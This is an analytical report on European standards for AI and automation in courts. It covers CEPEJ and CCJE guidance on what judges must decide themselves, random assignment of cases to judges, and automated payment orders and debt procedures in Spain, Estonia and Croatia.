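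The CCJE left no such room on decision-making, which "must, explicitly and implicitly, only be carried out by judges" and which they cannot delegate to technology. The word "implicitly" goes further than the 2011 opinion. The CCJE feared that judges who rely on software to find and weigh evidence would lose the skill to do so themselves, until output meant to support them became "the de facto decision". If many judges followed a trend the software identified, their judgments would feed back into the data and strengthen the trend. On this view, control over decisions would gradually pass to the people who design the tools, even though judges still signed every judgment.

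The opinion gives two reasons for keeping decisions with judges. First, many decisions involve discretion over the facts of a particular case. Second, judges develop the law, correcting or adding to it where it falls short. The second reason has little to do with demeanour and applies even to cases decided on paper, though few debt claims develop the law.

The CCJE also told ministries that judges should take part in buying, designing and controlling court technology and should agree to its introduction, particularly where a ministry runs court administration. This is harder to satisfy than a promise that the judge will sign at the end, because design choices that officials might otherwise settle in a technical specification would need judges' agreement.

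The opinion's declared scope excludes AI that replaces human decisions, yet the principle just quoted rules out fully automated decisions. Elsewhere the CCJE reported, without objecting, that states already used automated proceedings for small claims and simple procedural matters. It also suggested that software could pick out cases suitable for automatic processing. These passages are hard to reconcile unless some court orders do not count as decisions.

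The judges also recalled that a defendant's physical absence from a hearing once breached Article 6, whereas a good video link can now count as presence under certain conditions. In 2011 they had warned that video gives the judge a less direct view of a witness. Ministries can therefore expect some of today's limits to change, although the CCJE did not suggest that the rule on decision-making was one of them.

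### The 2025 Guidelines, from permitted uses to reserved matters

CEPEJ's guidelines on generative AI for courts, adopted in December 2025, are the most detailed of these texts. A working group prepared them with contributions from Javier Ercilla García, a Spanish judge, and drew on earlier work by CEPEJ's Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board, including the *Reflections of the AIAB on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

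CEPEJ begins by saying that a court should identify its problem and consider conventional technology before turning to generative AI. The court should use generative AI only when other solutions would not work or would work inefficiently.

In paragraphs 17 to 21, CEPEJ lists suitable uses, noting that the list is not complete. A system could forecast workload, help allocate cases and detect claims that raise the same legal question. It could produce minutes of hearings, index long files and copy names, dates and amounts into templates. Chatbots could explain procedure in plain language. A system could also help the judge by drafting standard documents, summarising judgments and appeals, suggesting case law, and setting out the defendant's answer beside each of the claimant's arguments.

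Paragraphs 24 to 26 describe unsuitable uses. Language models may help investigators collect evidence, but "should not replace the judicial assessment of evidence" at trial. CEPEJ also reserves questions about recent legislation, constitutional matters and compliance with international treaties for people. It says courts should not entrust AI with cases that need a new interpretation of legal rules or an analysis of abstract principles.

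To apply the rule on new interpretation, someone has to notice that a case is new. Suppose 400 borrowers face claims under the same standard contract, and one raises an objection to a term that no court has considered. A tool that groups similar claims for uniform treatment, one of the suitable uses, could put her case with the other 399. CEPEJ does not assign anyone to look for such cases before the system sorts them. A ministry could fix this by requiring a person to read every defence before a case joins a group.

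#### Three phases and a list of pilot fields

CEPEJ recommends introducing these uses gradually. Before starting, courts should audit their readiness, train staff and set up oversight committees. The first phase covers functions that "do not directly impact judicial decision-making", such as extracting data and helping to allocate cases. The second phase adds drafting routine orders, comparing the parties' submissions and making a preliminary check of whether an appeal meets the formal requirements. In this phase, courts should compare work done with and without the tool and check decisions for bias.

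The third phase requires a positive evaluation of the earlier ones, separate approval for each step and a plan for going back. It starts with case-law research and summaries, then moves to outlines of where the parties agree and disagree. In the last step, for highly standardised procedures with settled case law, the system may propose drafts that incorporate that case law. A person must still carry out the legal analysis, make the decision and approve every output.

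This order ranks the phases sensibly by how visible the system's influence is, but less reliably by risk. A wrong date extracted in the first phase can decide a debt case, and a judge may catch a weak argument in a draft more easily than a false date in a form. Courts that check the third phase most closely could therefore miss the most important mistakes in debt cases.

Paragraph 36 lists the fields for pilot projects: payment orders, claims for fixed amounts, "verbal trials of small amounts", standard administrative fines, and employment claims for undisputed sums. All the evidence should be in documents. "Verbal trials" probably translates *juicio verbal*, Spain's shorter civil procedure, so other states will have to find an equivalent. These fields all involve low stakes and simple proof, but people who owe small sums are the least likely to have a lawyer who could spot an error.

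Under paragraph 37, matters that affect fundamental rights, involve minors or people without legal capacity, or could deprive someone of liberty "require full human judicial intervention", and AI may give only technical support. The category of fundamental rights needs a narrower definition than CEPEJ gives. A fair trial is a fundamental right, so a literal reading would cover every lawsuit, leaving no cases for the pilots.

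The paragraphs on detention also fit poorly with this rule, because a recommendation about someone's liberty goes well beyond technical support. In them, CEPEJ asks for readable explanations of AI recommendations that affect liberty and for human review of AI-assisted decisions that could lead to detention. It even proposes systems that promote alternatives to prison. Given what the Convention requires for people under arrest, a ministry would be safer following paragraph 37.

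#### The authority of judges

Paragraphs 55 to 58 set out the general rule. Judicial power belongs exclusively to judges, who should not delegate "decision-making, legal reasoning, and evidentiary assessment" to generative AI. AI systems may perform auxiliary and preparatory tasks that support human judgment without replacing it. Judges bear sole responsibility for their decisions, must understand the tool's limits, and should review its output thoroughly before using it. They may decline to receive suggestions and need not justify departing from one. This right to decline conflicts with a different paragraph, on setting AI use by law; the conflict is discussed in the section on a judge's approval.

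CEPEJ adds that designers should not make models as persuasive as possible, that parties have a right to know which parts of a decision were made with AI assistance, and that the state should be responsible for any harm. Paragraph 63 calls for "meaningful access to a human judge" and a ban on fully automated judicial decisions.

The table sets out the result task by task. The phase in brackets shows how early CEPEJ would let a court introduce the use.

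| Task | What a system may do | What the judge keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning cases (first phase) | Help to allocate them | Oversight, under criteria that the judiciary has agreed, according to the CCJE |
| Reading the file (first phase) | Extract names, dates and sums | Review before any of it enters a decision |
| Comparing submissions (second phase) | Mark disputed issues and link arguments to replies | Legal reasoning on those issues |
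| Routine orders (second phase) | Help to draft them | Review and responsibility |
| Formal check of an appeal (second phase) | Make a preliminary analysis | The decision |
| Research and summaries (third phase) | Suggest case law and summarise documents | Checking summaries against the originals |
| Judgment in a highly standardised case (end of third phase) | Propose a draft with the relevant case law | Analysis, decision and approval of every output |
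| Evidence | Help to collect it during an investigation | Its assessment at trial |
| New or abstract questions of law | Take no part in the interpretation | The interpretation |
| Compliance with the constitution or treaties | Take no part in the assessment | The whole assessment |
| Minors, legal incapacity, liberty, fundamental rights | Give technical support | Full intervention |

The row on standardised judgments is the hardest to reconcile with the ban on delegating legal reasoning. A draft judgment consists largely of legal reasoning, and a system that chooses which precedents to include has already done some of it. CEPEJ relies on the judge's later analysis to make the reasoning her own, but whether this works depends on what she does with the draft.

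CEPEJ makes two further demands that would be difficult to meet. It says courts should use only interpretable models that reveal their internal decision-making, which would probably exclude every large language model now on the market. It also wants judicial authorities to have exclusive control of the data and technology, but its executive summary gives that control to whichever public authority provides the courts' information technology, which in many states is the ministry. The CCJE would plainly prefer judicial control.

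### What changed between 2018 and 2025

In 2018 CEPEJ worried mainly about software that predicts judgments, but by 2025 it worried mainly about software that writes text. In October 2025 its network of national representatives answered a survey on generative AI, with 33 of the 43 states approached taking part. CEPEJ reports that 46% confirmed its use in their courts, mostly for summaries and other editorial help. None mentioned using it to produce numerical estimates of case outcomes. Of those that used it, 74% used standard products such as Copilot or ChatGPT, although CEPEJ prefers tools made for courts.

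CEPEJ also changed how it sorts uses of AI. The Charter graded them by type of tool, with case-law search in one grade and criminal profiling in another. The Guidelines also sort them by the stage of the work and the kind of case, so the same drafting tool may help with a payment order but not with a child custody case. This suits generative AI better, because one product can perform most of the tasks in the table.

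A litigant's position is less clear under the Guidelines than under the 2018 Charter, which gave her a right to object to AI processing and go straight to a court. The Guidelines guarantee her access to a human judge and information about which parts of the decision AI assisted, but they give the explicit right to decline AI to the judge. The Charter's principles still apply, so the litigant has not lost her right to object. However, the Guidelines contain no procedure for a borrower who objects to a judge using an AI summary of her defence.

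CEPEJ's position on the weight of past decisions has shifted. The Charter rejected tools that tie a judge to the mass of earlier judgments, because they could make case law rigid. The Guidelines allow tools that find patterns across similar cases, warn of possible inconsistencies and produce drafts based on the results. CEPEJ can answer that judges remain free to depart from all of this without giving reasons, and that parties benefit when courts treat like cases alike. But the CCJE's concern about self-reinforcing trends applies even if judges are not formally obliged to follow the tools. If most judges accept a draft based on earlier judgments, the next draft will draw on the resulting judgments too.

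### Whether a payment order is a "decision"

None of these texts defines "judicial decision", though the strictest rules in them depend on the term. The gap matters most for payment orders.

Read literally, the CCJE's 2023 principle forbids this. An order to pay €6,000 has legal effects, and the bank can eventually enforce it if the borrower does nothing. The principle also covers technology in general, so a ministry could not avoid it by using fixed rules instead of AI. This is the more protective reading, and it fits what a debtor would understand by a court decision.

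The same body's texts also support the opposite reading. In 2011 the CCJE allowed technology to replace procedural steps that lead to an "individualised decision of a case on the merits". A payment order involves no such examination of the individual case and lapses if the defendant objects. The 2011 opinion cited the EU's regulation on a European payment order as an example of the electronic filing it wanted to encourage. In 2023 the CCJE reported automated small-claims procedures without criticism.

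CEPEJ's Guidelines are firmer, but they concern generative AI. They include payment orders among the pilot fields and require human approval of every output in those fields, so generative AI may not issue a payment order alone. CEPEJ also calls for a ban on total automation. The wording is general, but it appears in a list of safeguards for generative systems, so it is uncertain whether CEPEJ meant the ban to cover a program that checks a form and applies a statutory interest rate.

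The texts seem to tolerate rule-based payment orders if an objection brings the case before a judge. This conclusion rests on the two bodies not having criticised such orders, which is weak support for a law that would affect hundreds of thousands of debtors. A ministry that adopts such orders should specify in the statute whether an unopposed order is a judicial decision and who is responsible for it.

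### What the bodies know about practice

CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026), adopted in June, surveys the tools that its network reported during 2025. CEPEJ's Advisory Board, a small group of experts set up in 2022 to follow up the Charter, drafted it. The report places 33 of the 51 new tools under decision support and only two under prediction of outcomes, though many tools belong to two categories. One Bulgarian tool appears to do both. It looks for patterns in anonymised judgments, predicts outcomes and generates draft judicial acts from binding case law and decisions that senior judges have selected. Germany's StruKI project helps with legal aid applications and with cost orders in mass proceedings.

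The Advisory Board says it has received no reports of fully automated decision-making without any human supervision. This evidence is useful but limited, because most of the information comes from the states themselves and even a monthly audit might count as supervision. The statement could be true even if some courts issue orders that nobody reads individually.

AI reportedly makes legal work faster, but CEPEJ has no evidence that it makes justice fairer or decisions more accurate. States do not yet systematically collect and analyse data on the tools' effects, and courts often adopt technology for its own sake. This is troubling for the phased approach, because under the Guidelines a court should not reach the third phase without a positive evaluation. Research and drafting tools that belong to that phase are already spreading, so some courts have probably skipped the evaluation or measured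 only speed.

CEPEJ's proposed remedy is an observatory on AI in justice. *First steps towards an artificial intelligence observatory in the domain of justice* (2026) records that CEPEJ's working group discussed the plan in March 2026 and intends to build the observatory from the existing list of tools. The June plenary supported the idea. The observatory would bring together that list, the national network and the Advisory Board, and the secretariat would write to members about the money it may need. CEPEJ also conceded that keeping the present list up to date takes a lot of work. Figures on errors, successful appeals and the number of drafts that judges reject would help ministries far more than a longer list, which would add little to what they know.

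Two other projects may produce some of this evidence or clarify where the line falls. CEPEJ plans a report for 2027 on the effects of digitalisation and AI on judicial systems, and is preparing a charter on users' trust and human-centred justice. It scheduled its next plenary for 3 and 4 December 2026 in Strasbourg.

The CCJE may address automated decisions sooner. Its *Opinion No. 29* concerns AI in judicial decision-making, part of which the CCJE left out of its 2023 opinion. It scheduled the draft for adoption at its plenary of 4 to 6 November 2026. John Sorabji, a legal scholar at University College London who also drafted the 2023 text, prepared the draft's structure, which a working group discussed in Porto in April (CCJE, 2026).

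## Assigning cases to judges

CEPEJ puts help with allocating cases in the first phase of its Guidelines, among the uses it considers furthest from the decision. On 19 February 2026, its list of court tools had 43 systems under triage, allocation and workflow automation, more than under any other heading except decision support. Allocation software can send a case to the department that deals with its subject, or it can pick the judge who will decide it. Staff usually notice when a case reaches the wrong department, and they can move it. But if someone manipulates the choice of judge, the result may change and nobody may notice, because the case still goes to a qualified judge.

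### Sorting appeals by subject

The French Court of Cassation's routing tool sorts civil appeals by subject. Each appeal reaches the court as a PDF brief in which a lawyer sets out the grounds. Until 2020, lawyers and judges in the court's research service read every brief and chose its subject code. *Préparer la Cour de cassation de demain* (Cour de cassation, 2025) explains how a program took over the first sort.

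The court's lawyers told the data scientist which parts of a brief reveal its subject, so the program could ignore the rest. The program weights the words in those parts by a standard method called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). In its simplest form, the method multiplies the number of times a word occurs in a brief by log(N/n), where N is the number of briefs in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. A word that occurs in every brief, such as "appeal", scores zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. "Dismissal" scores highly in an employment case because few other briefs contain it. Staff had already sorted tens of thousands of briefs, and the program learned from these which weighted words went with which chamber. Connecting the program to the court's 2004 case management system took a year, six times as long as building it.

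Djemni-Wagner's label of "pure automation" does not fit the tool, because no lawyer decided how much the word "dismissal" should count. The difference between written rules and a trained program matters most when the law changes. Under written rules, an official would add a line sending cases under the new statute to a particular chamber. A trained program has no earlier cases under that statute, so it sorts the first ones by their resemblance to older disputes until staff have corrected enough of them to retrain it. A ministry that buys such a tool as "automation" may forget to budget for measuring its errors and retraining it.

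The tool chooses the right chamber in about 90% of cases. The French Ministry of Justice's *Références statistiques Justice* (2025) records 13,525 new civil cases at the court in 2024. If each case produced a brief, the tool would send about 1,350 briefs a year to the wrong chamber. The real number is probably lower, because some appellants give up before they file a brief. Djemni-Wagner's slides give a total of 130,000 briefs since 2010, or about 8,000 a year if the count is complete, which would mean about 800 errors a year. Based on these two estimates, the tool would misdirect about three to six briefs each working day.

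Specialist lawyers and judges can both catch these mistakes before a hearing. The research service has an office for each civil chamber, staffed by lawyers who specialise in that chamber's subjects. They receive the sorted briefs, correct errors and give each case one of more than 900 detailed codes, which link it to a section of a chamber. Judges in the chamber then check the result. An employment lawyer who opens a brief about a patent will see the problem at once, so a mistake usually wastes only a little staff time.

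The Cour de cassation estimates that the whole sorting process still takes 25 to 40% of the working time of twelve lawyers, equivalent to three to five full-time posts. With a working year of about 1,600 hours, that is 20 minutes to an hour per brief. The lawyers presumably spend most of that time reading the brief and choosing the detailed code, since moving a case to another chamber should be quick.

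The court's working group on AI considered removing or reducing the human check. It scored the idea from 0 to 3 on several criteria, giving it 3 for compatibility with fundamental rights, 2 for efficiency and 0 for improved quality. The main obstacle was a shortage of labelled examples for the 900 codes, and staff would have had to supply them. More data could therefore remove the court's reason for keeping people in this task, so sorting cases by subject is not a part of judging that must remain human. A court that drops the check should still let someone in the chamber send a case back.

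The working group was stricter about the next step, in which the chamber decides how large a panel should hear the case. If the court has already settled the legal question, the case goes to a smaller panel. A tool that finds precedents could suggest the smaller panel, but the group wanted the choice to remain strictly human. In 2024 the court rejected 4,343 appeals, three in ten of the cases it closed, without giving specific reasons. A case that looks routine may therefore get less attention and a shorter explanation. If it contains a new legal argument, the smaller panel may miss it too, because judges don't expect one in a case labelled routine.

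### Why nobody may choose the judge

Many European constitutions contain the principle of the lawful judge, which requires general rules to determine who hears a case. Article 101 of Germany's constitution forbids removing anyone from the jurisdiction of their lawful judge, and Article 25 of Italy's protects access to the "natural judge" whom the law has designated in advance. The principle is meant to stop anyone from choosing a judge for the decision she is likely to give.

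In German courts, a committee of judges adopts an allocation plan before each year begins. The plan may distribute cases by the first letter of the defendant's surname, for example, or by order of arrival. In 1997 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that panels with more members than a case needs must also settle in advance who will sit. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers recommended in 2010 that member states allocate cases by objective criteria set beforehand, so that nobody with an interest in the outcome can influence the choice of judge.

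The European Convention on Human Rights does not mention the lawful judge, but its requirement of a tribunal "established by law" can have a similar effect. In *DMD Group v. Slovakia* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 6 where a court president had reassigned an enforcement case to himself and decided it the same day. The problem was the court president's discretion, which software could have restricted.

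The choice of judge can also matter to the borrower who owes the bank €6,000. One judge may reject a claim if the payment record is incomplete, while a colleague may let the bank supply the missing pages later. A bank that files hundreds of claims will soon learn which judge is more lenient, and if cases go to judges strictly in turn, it may be able to time its claims to reach that judge. The borrower has only one case and doesn't know how the judges differ. A fixed rule stops the court president from choosing the judge, but it does not always stop a party who can predict its result.

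### How a random draw works

Random assignment deals with both problems. A clerk registers the case and its type, and the program lists the judges who hear such cases. It removes anyone who is absent or has a conflict of interest and may weight the remaining judges by workload. It then picks a judge at random and records the result.

Suppose three judges are available, two full-time and one half-time. If the program gives them weights of 1, 1 and 0.5, their chances of receiving the next case are 40%, 40% and 20%. If an official then marks both full-time judges as absent just before a sensitive case enters the draw, the half-time judge is certain to receive it, even though the random number generator works correctly and an inspection of the code would reveal no fault.

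Assigning cases at random also shows the limits of defining automation by its output. The program is rule-based because people wrote every rule in it, but it can send the same case to a different judge each time it runs. An auditor can repeat a draw only if the system has kept the random number, the list of available judges and their weights.

Statistics cannot fully replace those records. With ten equally weighted judges, a particular judge has a one in a thousand chance of receiving three given cases in a row. But across hundreds of court departments, some such runs will occur by chance. A suspicious pattern is therefore a good reason to examine the records, but it is weak evidence of manipulation by itself.

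The weights are also hard to set, because cases take very different amounts of time. The Court of Cassation's working group looked at whether AI could estimate how long each appeal would take. It concluded that the relevant factors were too varied to measure and weigh reliably, and it expected no gain in quality or efficiency. Courts can use rough weights instead, but someone has to choose them, and that choice changes each litigant's chance of getting a particular judge.

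The lawful judge principle is meant to prevent anyone from steering cases, and a properly run random draw may do this better than a predictable rota. The German method fits a strict reading of the principle better, because in a draw nobody knows the judge's name until the program picks it. The law needs to fix the procedure for a draw beforehand, including who takes part and when the court may repeat it.

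### Poland's dispute over the algorithm

Since 2018, Poland's ordinary courts have assigned cases to judges at random through a national system (SLPS, in its Polish initials) run by the justice ministry. The government said this was meant to stop court presidents from choosing which judge got a case, which is a reasonable aim. But the justice minister was also prosecutor general, so the person whose ministry ran the draw also headed the service that brought most criminal prosecutions.

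The ministry refused to disclose the algorithm, which it treated as technical information the public had no right to see. A transparency foundation challenged the refusal in the administrative courts. In 2021 the Supreme Administrative Court held that the algorithm was public information, and the ministry then published a description of how it worked.

The litigation gave people access to the rules, but it did not show that anyone had rigged a draw, and the published description could not rule this out. Someone who suspects manipulation needs to know which judges the system counted as available that day, who entered the absences, and whether staff cancelled an earlier draw. They also need proof that the program in use matches the published rules. The ministry should have expected the demand for disclosure, because a system introduced to create trust is unlikely to do so if the public cannot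 check that it is fair.

### Where allocation belongs in CEPEJ's phases

CEPEJ's first phase is a sensible place for the kind of sorting the Court of Cassation does, but it is much less suitable for choosing an individual judge. Paragraph 17 of the Guidelines mentions help with allocation in the same sentence as finding claims that raise the same legal question, which suggests that CEPEJ was thinking about allocation by subject matter. But the paragraph does not distinguish this from the choice of judge, so a ministry could read it as covering both.

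Generative AI has no useful part in a random draw, which needs only a short conventional program. A model could instead match each case to the judge whose past work suits it best, which might make better use of expertise. But the court would then be choosing a judge for a particular case based on how she had decided others, which the lawful-judge principle is supposed to prevent. Courts can use expertise more safely by creating specialised sections under published rules and drawing a judge from within them.

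The draw therefore does not need to remain human, and there are good reasons to keep people away from it. People must still write the rules and take responsibility for exceptions. If a judge falls ill or withdraws, the court may need to reassign her cases urgently. A named judge should record the reason for each reassignment, and the court should choose the replacement by another draw wherever possible.

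### Who controls the software

Whoever runs an assignment system can influence assignments without changing the random function. They maintain the list of judges, set the weights, decide which urgent cases bypass the draw and install updates. They also give administrators access and decide how long to keep the records. When a ministry runs the system, these powers give the government influence over case assignment, which many constitutions have tried to prevent.

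The European Network of Councils for the Judiciary (ENCJ) represents the national bodies that protect judges' independence and, in some countries, manage the courts. Its interim *Report of the ENCJ Digital Justice Forum* (2026) compares three ways to run court technology.

| Who runs the system | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Justice ministry | Direct access to public money; clear political accountability | Risk of interference, or the appearance of it; slow response to courts' needs |
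| Judicial council or similar body | Independent operation; faster adaptation to courts' needs | Harder access to money; judges must build up technical expertise |
| Independent institution with a judicial majority on its board | Stability and specialist skills | Needs new legislation; may become isolated and less accountable |

ENCJ favours control by the judiciary if judicial councils have the necessary expertise, but accepts that national traditions differ. This preference is unsurprising, since its members would gain power. Its draft outline for future guidelines would also let a council that lacks the technical capacity choose to hand design and management to another institution, even one within the executive.

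The Court of Cassation is a small-scale example of a court controlling its own software. It has its own information systems department and a ten-person innovation team, and it reports that developing tools in-house costs much less than hiring contractors and gives it better control of the data. But it had only two data scientists in 2025, and many courts would struggle to employ even one, so ministries will probably keep running much of Europe's court software.

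ENCJ sets conditions that apply whoever runs the system. Judicial councils should have a veto over the design, approval and introduction of applications for courts. The judiciary should help approve administrators with extensive access, and it should be able to read logs that nobody can erase. A veto could stop a ministry from introducing unfair weights, but it would not stop an administrator from marking two judges absent on a particular morning. The log would record who had done it, but someone outside the ministry would have to check it.

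Judges have less influence when they are consulted after a software pilot than when they can veto its design. After the Italian ministry's Copilot pilot, the judges' governing council allowed the assistant access to court documents but asked for corrections, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Consulting the council after the pilot may be acceptable for an office assistant that a judge can ignore. But an assignment system affects judges and litigants from the first case it assigns, so the council needs to approve it before it goes into use.

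## Deciding uncontested claims by fixed rules

Many debt claims never need a judge, because the debtor does not dispute them. Many European states use payment orders for these claims. This procedure is the closest courts come to deciding cases without a judge, and in some countries judges had largely stopped handling it before it was automated.

### How silence becomes an enforceable debt

In Spain, a bank files a form stating that a borrower owes it €6,000 and attaches papers such as the loan contract. The court office checks that the claim is for money, that the money is due and that documents support the claim. It then orders her to pay or object within 20 days. If she pays, the case ends. If she objects, a judge hears both sides. If she does neither, the court clerk, who in Spain is a qualified lawyer with their own powers, issues a decree closing the procedure. The law firm Belzuz explains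 that the decree is an enforceable title, so the bank can use it to have her wages or bank account seized.

In an ordinary case, a judge would have to find that the debtor borrowed the money and has not repaid it. When the debtor does not contest the claim, nobody makes that finding, because her silence legally takes its place. A German payment order must include a notice to the debtor that the court has not examined whether the creditor is entitled to the money.

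The procedure is so easy to automate because the court relies on the defendant's silence instead of making a finding. Software has trouble weighing evidence, but it can easily check whether the order was served, whether the time has run out and whether the file contains an objection. If it does, the software can pass the case to a judge with full jurisdiction.

Even counting days involves some law. Spain's 20-day limit counts only working days and excludes August. If the borrower receives the order on Monday 20 July 2026, she has until at least 15 September to respond. A program that counted calendar days would treat her as silent on 9 August, five weeks early, and would make the same mistake with everyone who received an order that summer.

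Payment orders are also attractive to automate because there are so many of them. CALESA's *Digital Reports on the Digitization of the Administration of Justice* (2025), written by a Spanish justice ministry official, puts them at about 60% of Spain's civil cases. In *Potential Implementation in Other European Countries of the Project*, a study from the University of Tirana's law faculty, Kola, Gogu and Rroga give a more cautious figure of up to 60% in some courts, taken from the ministry's own description of its system. They also note that Spain has had no upper limit on the sum claimed since 2011.

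### Automated, proactive and assisted acts in Spain

Spain's Royal Decree-Law 6/2023 sorts the work of court software into three categories (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2023). It defines an automated act as one that a properly programmed information system produces without human intervention in each case. Article 56 allows courts to automate simple procedural steps and simple decisions that need no legal interpretation. Its examples include numbering pages, archiving closed cases, issuing certificates and declaring a decision final. The list is not exhaustive, and it does not include payment orders.

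A proactive act is an automated act that the system starts by itself, using information from one file to produce a notice or an effect in another. Under Article 57, in an assisted act the system drafts all or part of a document. The draft has no legal force until a judge, prosecutor or clerk validates the final text. The system may produce a draft only when the user wants one, and the user must be free to change every word.

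The categories are less distinct in practice. CALESA classes the clearing of old criminal records as proactive, because a robot (here, a program that imitates a clerk's actions on screen) finds people with expired records before they apply to have them cleared. Yet the robot only prepares proposals, which a director general signs. Officials used to clear about 50,000 records a year, but about 146,000 were cleared in the robot's first week. A 40-hour week would have given the director general about one second per proposal, which is too little time to examine a record, so the signature makes the process look more assisted than it was.

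The decree-law also contains safeguards. Courts must be able to identify, trace and justify every automated act, perform it by hand, and reverse it. Article 58 requires the decision criteria to be public and objective, a rule that would have prevented the litigation in Poland over the assignment algorithm. But Article 56 does not state who may ask for a reversal, so it gives a debtor no express right to have a person redo the step.

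The law also leaves open whether the software may use AI. Julià-Pijoan (2026), in *Una cartografía de las actuaciones procesales automatizadas*, argues that it may not. He points out that Article 57 mentions data and algorithms, while Article 56 refers to a "properly programmed" system, a phrase Parliament first used in a 2007 law on electronic public services. In his view, that phrase fits only rule-based automation. Many learning systems also could not easily meet the requirement that every act be traceable and justifiable. His reading is persuasive, but it would leave the acts that courts perform with the least human involvement outside the safeguards of the EU AI Act.

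According to Kola and colleagues, the payment-order system uses AI to classify incoming documents and extract the relevant information, which robots then enter in the case management system. Extraction is the weak point, as in the French consumer-credit project. Spain has reduced the risk of misread figures by introducing a special filing form for payment orders. Its Ministry of Justice (2024) announced that the form would be available from 10 April that year, and lawyers have had to use it since February 2025. They type the sum into a box, so no model has to find it in a scan. A ministry with a small budget could copy the form first and may then need little AI.

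The robots register a claim, admit it or ask for corrections, propose the final decree, and help with enforcement by checking a register and carrying out electronic seizures. The word "propose" in CALESA's list suggests that a clerk still signs the decree, which makes the debt enforceable if the borrower has not responded. That would make the decree an assisted act. The list does not show whether anyone approves each admission. In *Robotización en Justicia* (2023), Spain's Ministry of Justice told the public that the steps it automates do not affect the judicial decision. That is true of numbering pages but harder to accept for admission, because admission leads to the order, and failing to respond to the order within 20 days can cost the borrower €6,000.

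### What the Spanish savings measure

In Šibenik, Olmedo Palacios reported that automation had handled more than 23.3 million transactions by 1 June 2026, saving the justice system 1.8 million hours and €26.1 million. That is about 4.6 minutes and €1.12 per transaction.

Four and a half minutes is about the length of a clerical task. CALESA gives the example of downloading a document from the courts' bank account system and uploading it to the case file. The task is simple, but delays in it used to hold up payments of child support and overdue rent. Most of the other uses that the ministry names are also administrative, including nationality applications and criminal records. The total is therefore almost no evidence of time saved in deciding cases. CALESA counted just over 136,000 automated operations in payment-order cases by May 2025. Even if that number had grown tenfold by June 2026,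 payment orders would make up only about 6% of the total, assuming that an operation is the same unit as a transaction.

The ministry estimated these figures itself, and its slides do not explain how. The savings work out at €14.50 an hour, which looks more like a wage than the full cost of employing someone, so the ministry may have underestimated the money saved. It is more likely to have overestimated the hours. Officials would have needed almost three years at their old pace to clear the records that the robot cleared in a week. If the ministry counted those hours as saved, it included work that nobody would have done, so the courts did not gain that staff time, although people with expired convictions still benefited greatly.

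The claim about errors needs the most caution. According to CALESA, intensive tests on random samples ensure an error rate of 0%, but no sample can ensure that. If testers check 3,000 random transactions and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 0.1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Over 23.3 million transactions, that would be about 23,000 errors.

### Estonia's automatic orders and the "robot judge"

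In Estonia, a creditor with a money claim of up to €8,000 must apply through the national e-File system, and a special department of Pärnu County Court handles all applications. According to AI Justice Atlas, algorithms prepare the orders, and the system issues them automatically. Staff still decide whether the court has jurisdiction and check that the debtor has received the papers. The orders can be enforced in the same way as judgments.

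The Code of Civil Procedure allows an information system to make a payment order, or another order in the same expedited procedure, "in an automated manner", according to the lawyers Ginter and Lazonen (2021) in *A Questionnaire for Lawyers from Different Jurisdictions*.

AI Justice Atlas accurately calls the procedure as a whole semi-automated. But no person examines the point the debtor cares about, whether she owes the money, so the order is an automated decision. Estonia is still right to have staff deal with doubtful service, because silence can count against someone only if she knew about the claim, and doubtful service is much harder to reduce to a rule than a deadline. Estonia does less well on openness, because the official description includes no express notice to the parties that the first decision is produced semi-automatically. In Spain, by contrast, a court must be able to identify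 an automated act as automated.

In February 2022 the Estonian justice ministry denied that it was developing a "robot judge", either for small claims or to replace human judges in general. *Wired* had reported in March 2019 that the ministry had asked the government's chief data officer, Ott Velsberg, to design one for small claims. Articles such as the World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* spread the story, describing an AI that would analyse the documents and reach a decision that a human judge could revise.

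Other evidence supports the denial. In May 2021 Ginter and Lazonen reported that Estonian courts did not use AI at any stage. The automatic payment orders already existed, so they must have run on fixed rules. In *Digitalising Justice*, a study of Estonia for the EU's fundamental rights agency, Susi and Susi (2025) found no plans to bring AI into judicial decisions.

But the ministry has larger ambitions than its denial suggests. Susi and Susi also report that its IT strategy, probably written in 2020, lists the fast payment procedure among three areas where the courts are to use AI. The courts' development plan for 2024 to 2030 includes a second phase in which AI manages simpler procedures and helps to draft decisions, while judges keep final responsibility. In 2020 Chief Justice Villu Kõve did not rule out that AI might resolve some standard matters from beginning to end, with people stepping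 in only for disputes and appeals. The existing payment order procedure already works this way, but it doesn't use AI.

### A Croatian bankruptcy in a day

Croatia has applied the same idea to people who cannot pay, through a procedure that Crnčec presented in Šibenik. For example, Ivana, a hypothetical debtor, owes €2,100 on an old phone contract and an overdraft, and has paid nothing for three and a half years. The Financial Agency (FINA), a state-owned body that keeps records of unpaid debts, starts a case automatically because her debt is below about €2,600 and more than three years old. The case may go ahead only if she consents or does not respond. Ivana never opens the letter, so it can go ahead.

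The case then goes to court, which values the assets Ivana could be made to sell. She has a car worth €900. Since this is below the threshold of about €1,300, the court discharges her debt and informs FINA electronically. According to Crnčec's slides, such cases can end within one day, presumably not counting the time she had to answer the letter.

If the car were worth €1,800, the court would appoint an attorney or bankruptcy trustee as commissioner, with twelve months to sell it. If it sold for €1,600, Ivana would still owe €500, ignoring costs, and the court would discharge that remaining debt.

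Crnčec's title for his talk, "Automated preparation of decisions", is more accurate than the description in CEPEJ's abridged report of the meeting, which presents the talk as being about automated decision-making. The case starts automatically, but according to his slides the court values the assets, appoints a commissioner where necessary, and delivers the decision. Only the valuation calls for much judgement, since the other steps follow from whether the assets are valued above or below €1,300. A judge need not make the valuation, because the law lets a judicial adviser conduct the case.

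Silence costs the Spanish borrower €6,000, but here it frees Ivana from €2,100 of debt. The creditor now bears most of the risk of error, because valuing the car at €1,200 instead of €1,400 would wipe out the debt without a sale. The slides do not describe how a creditor could object to the valuation. Ivana also bears some risk, since if she never opens the letter, she may learn about her bankruptcy from the commissioner who comes for the car. But a state can more easily justify treating silence as consent when the silent person usually gains from it.

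### When silence is not consent

The main objection to automatic payment orders is that people often leave a claim unanswered for reasons unrelated to whether it is right. Some never receive the order, and others are ill, afraid or no longer opening their post. The case law of the European Court of Human Rights makes it doubtful that such silence waives the right to a court, and EU consumer law goes further by requiring courts to protect consumers who have not asked for protection.

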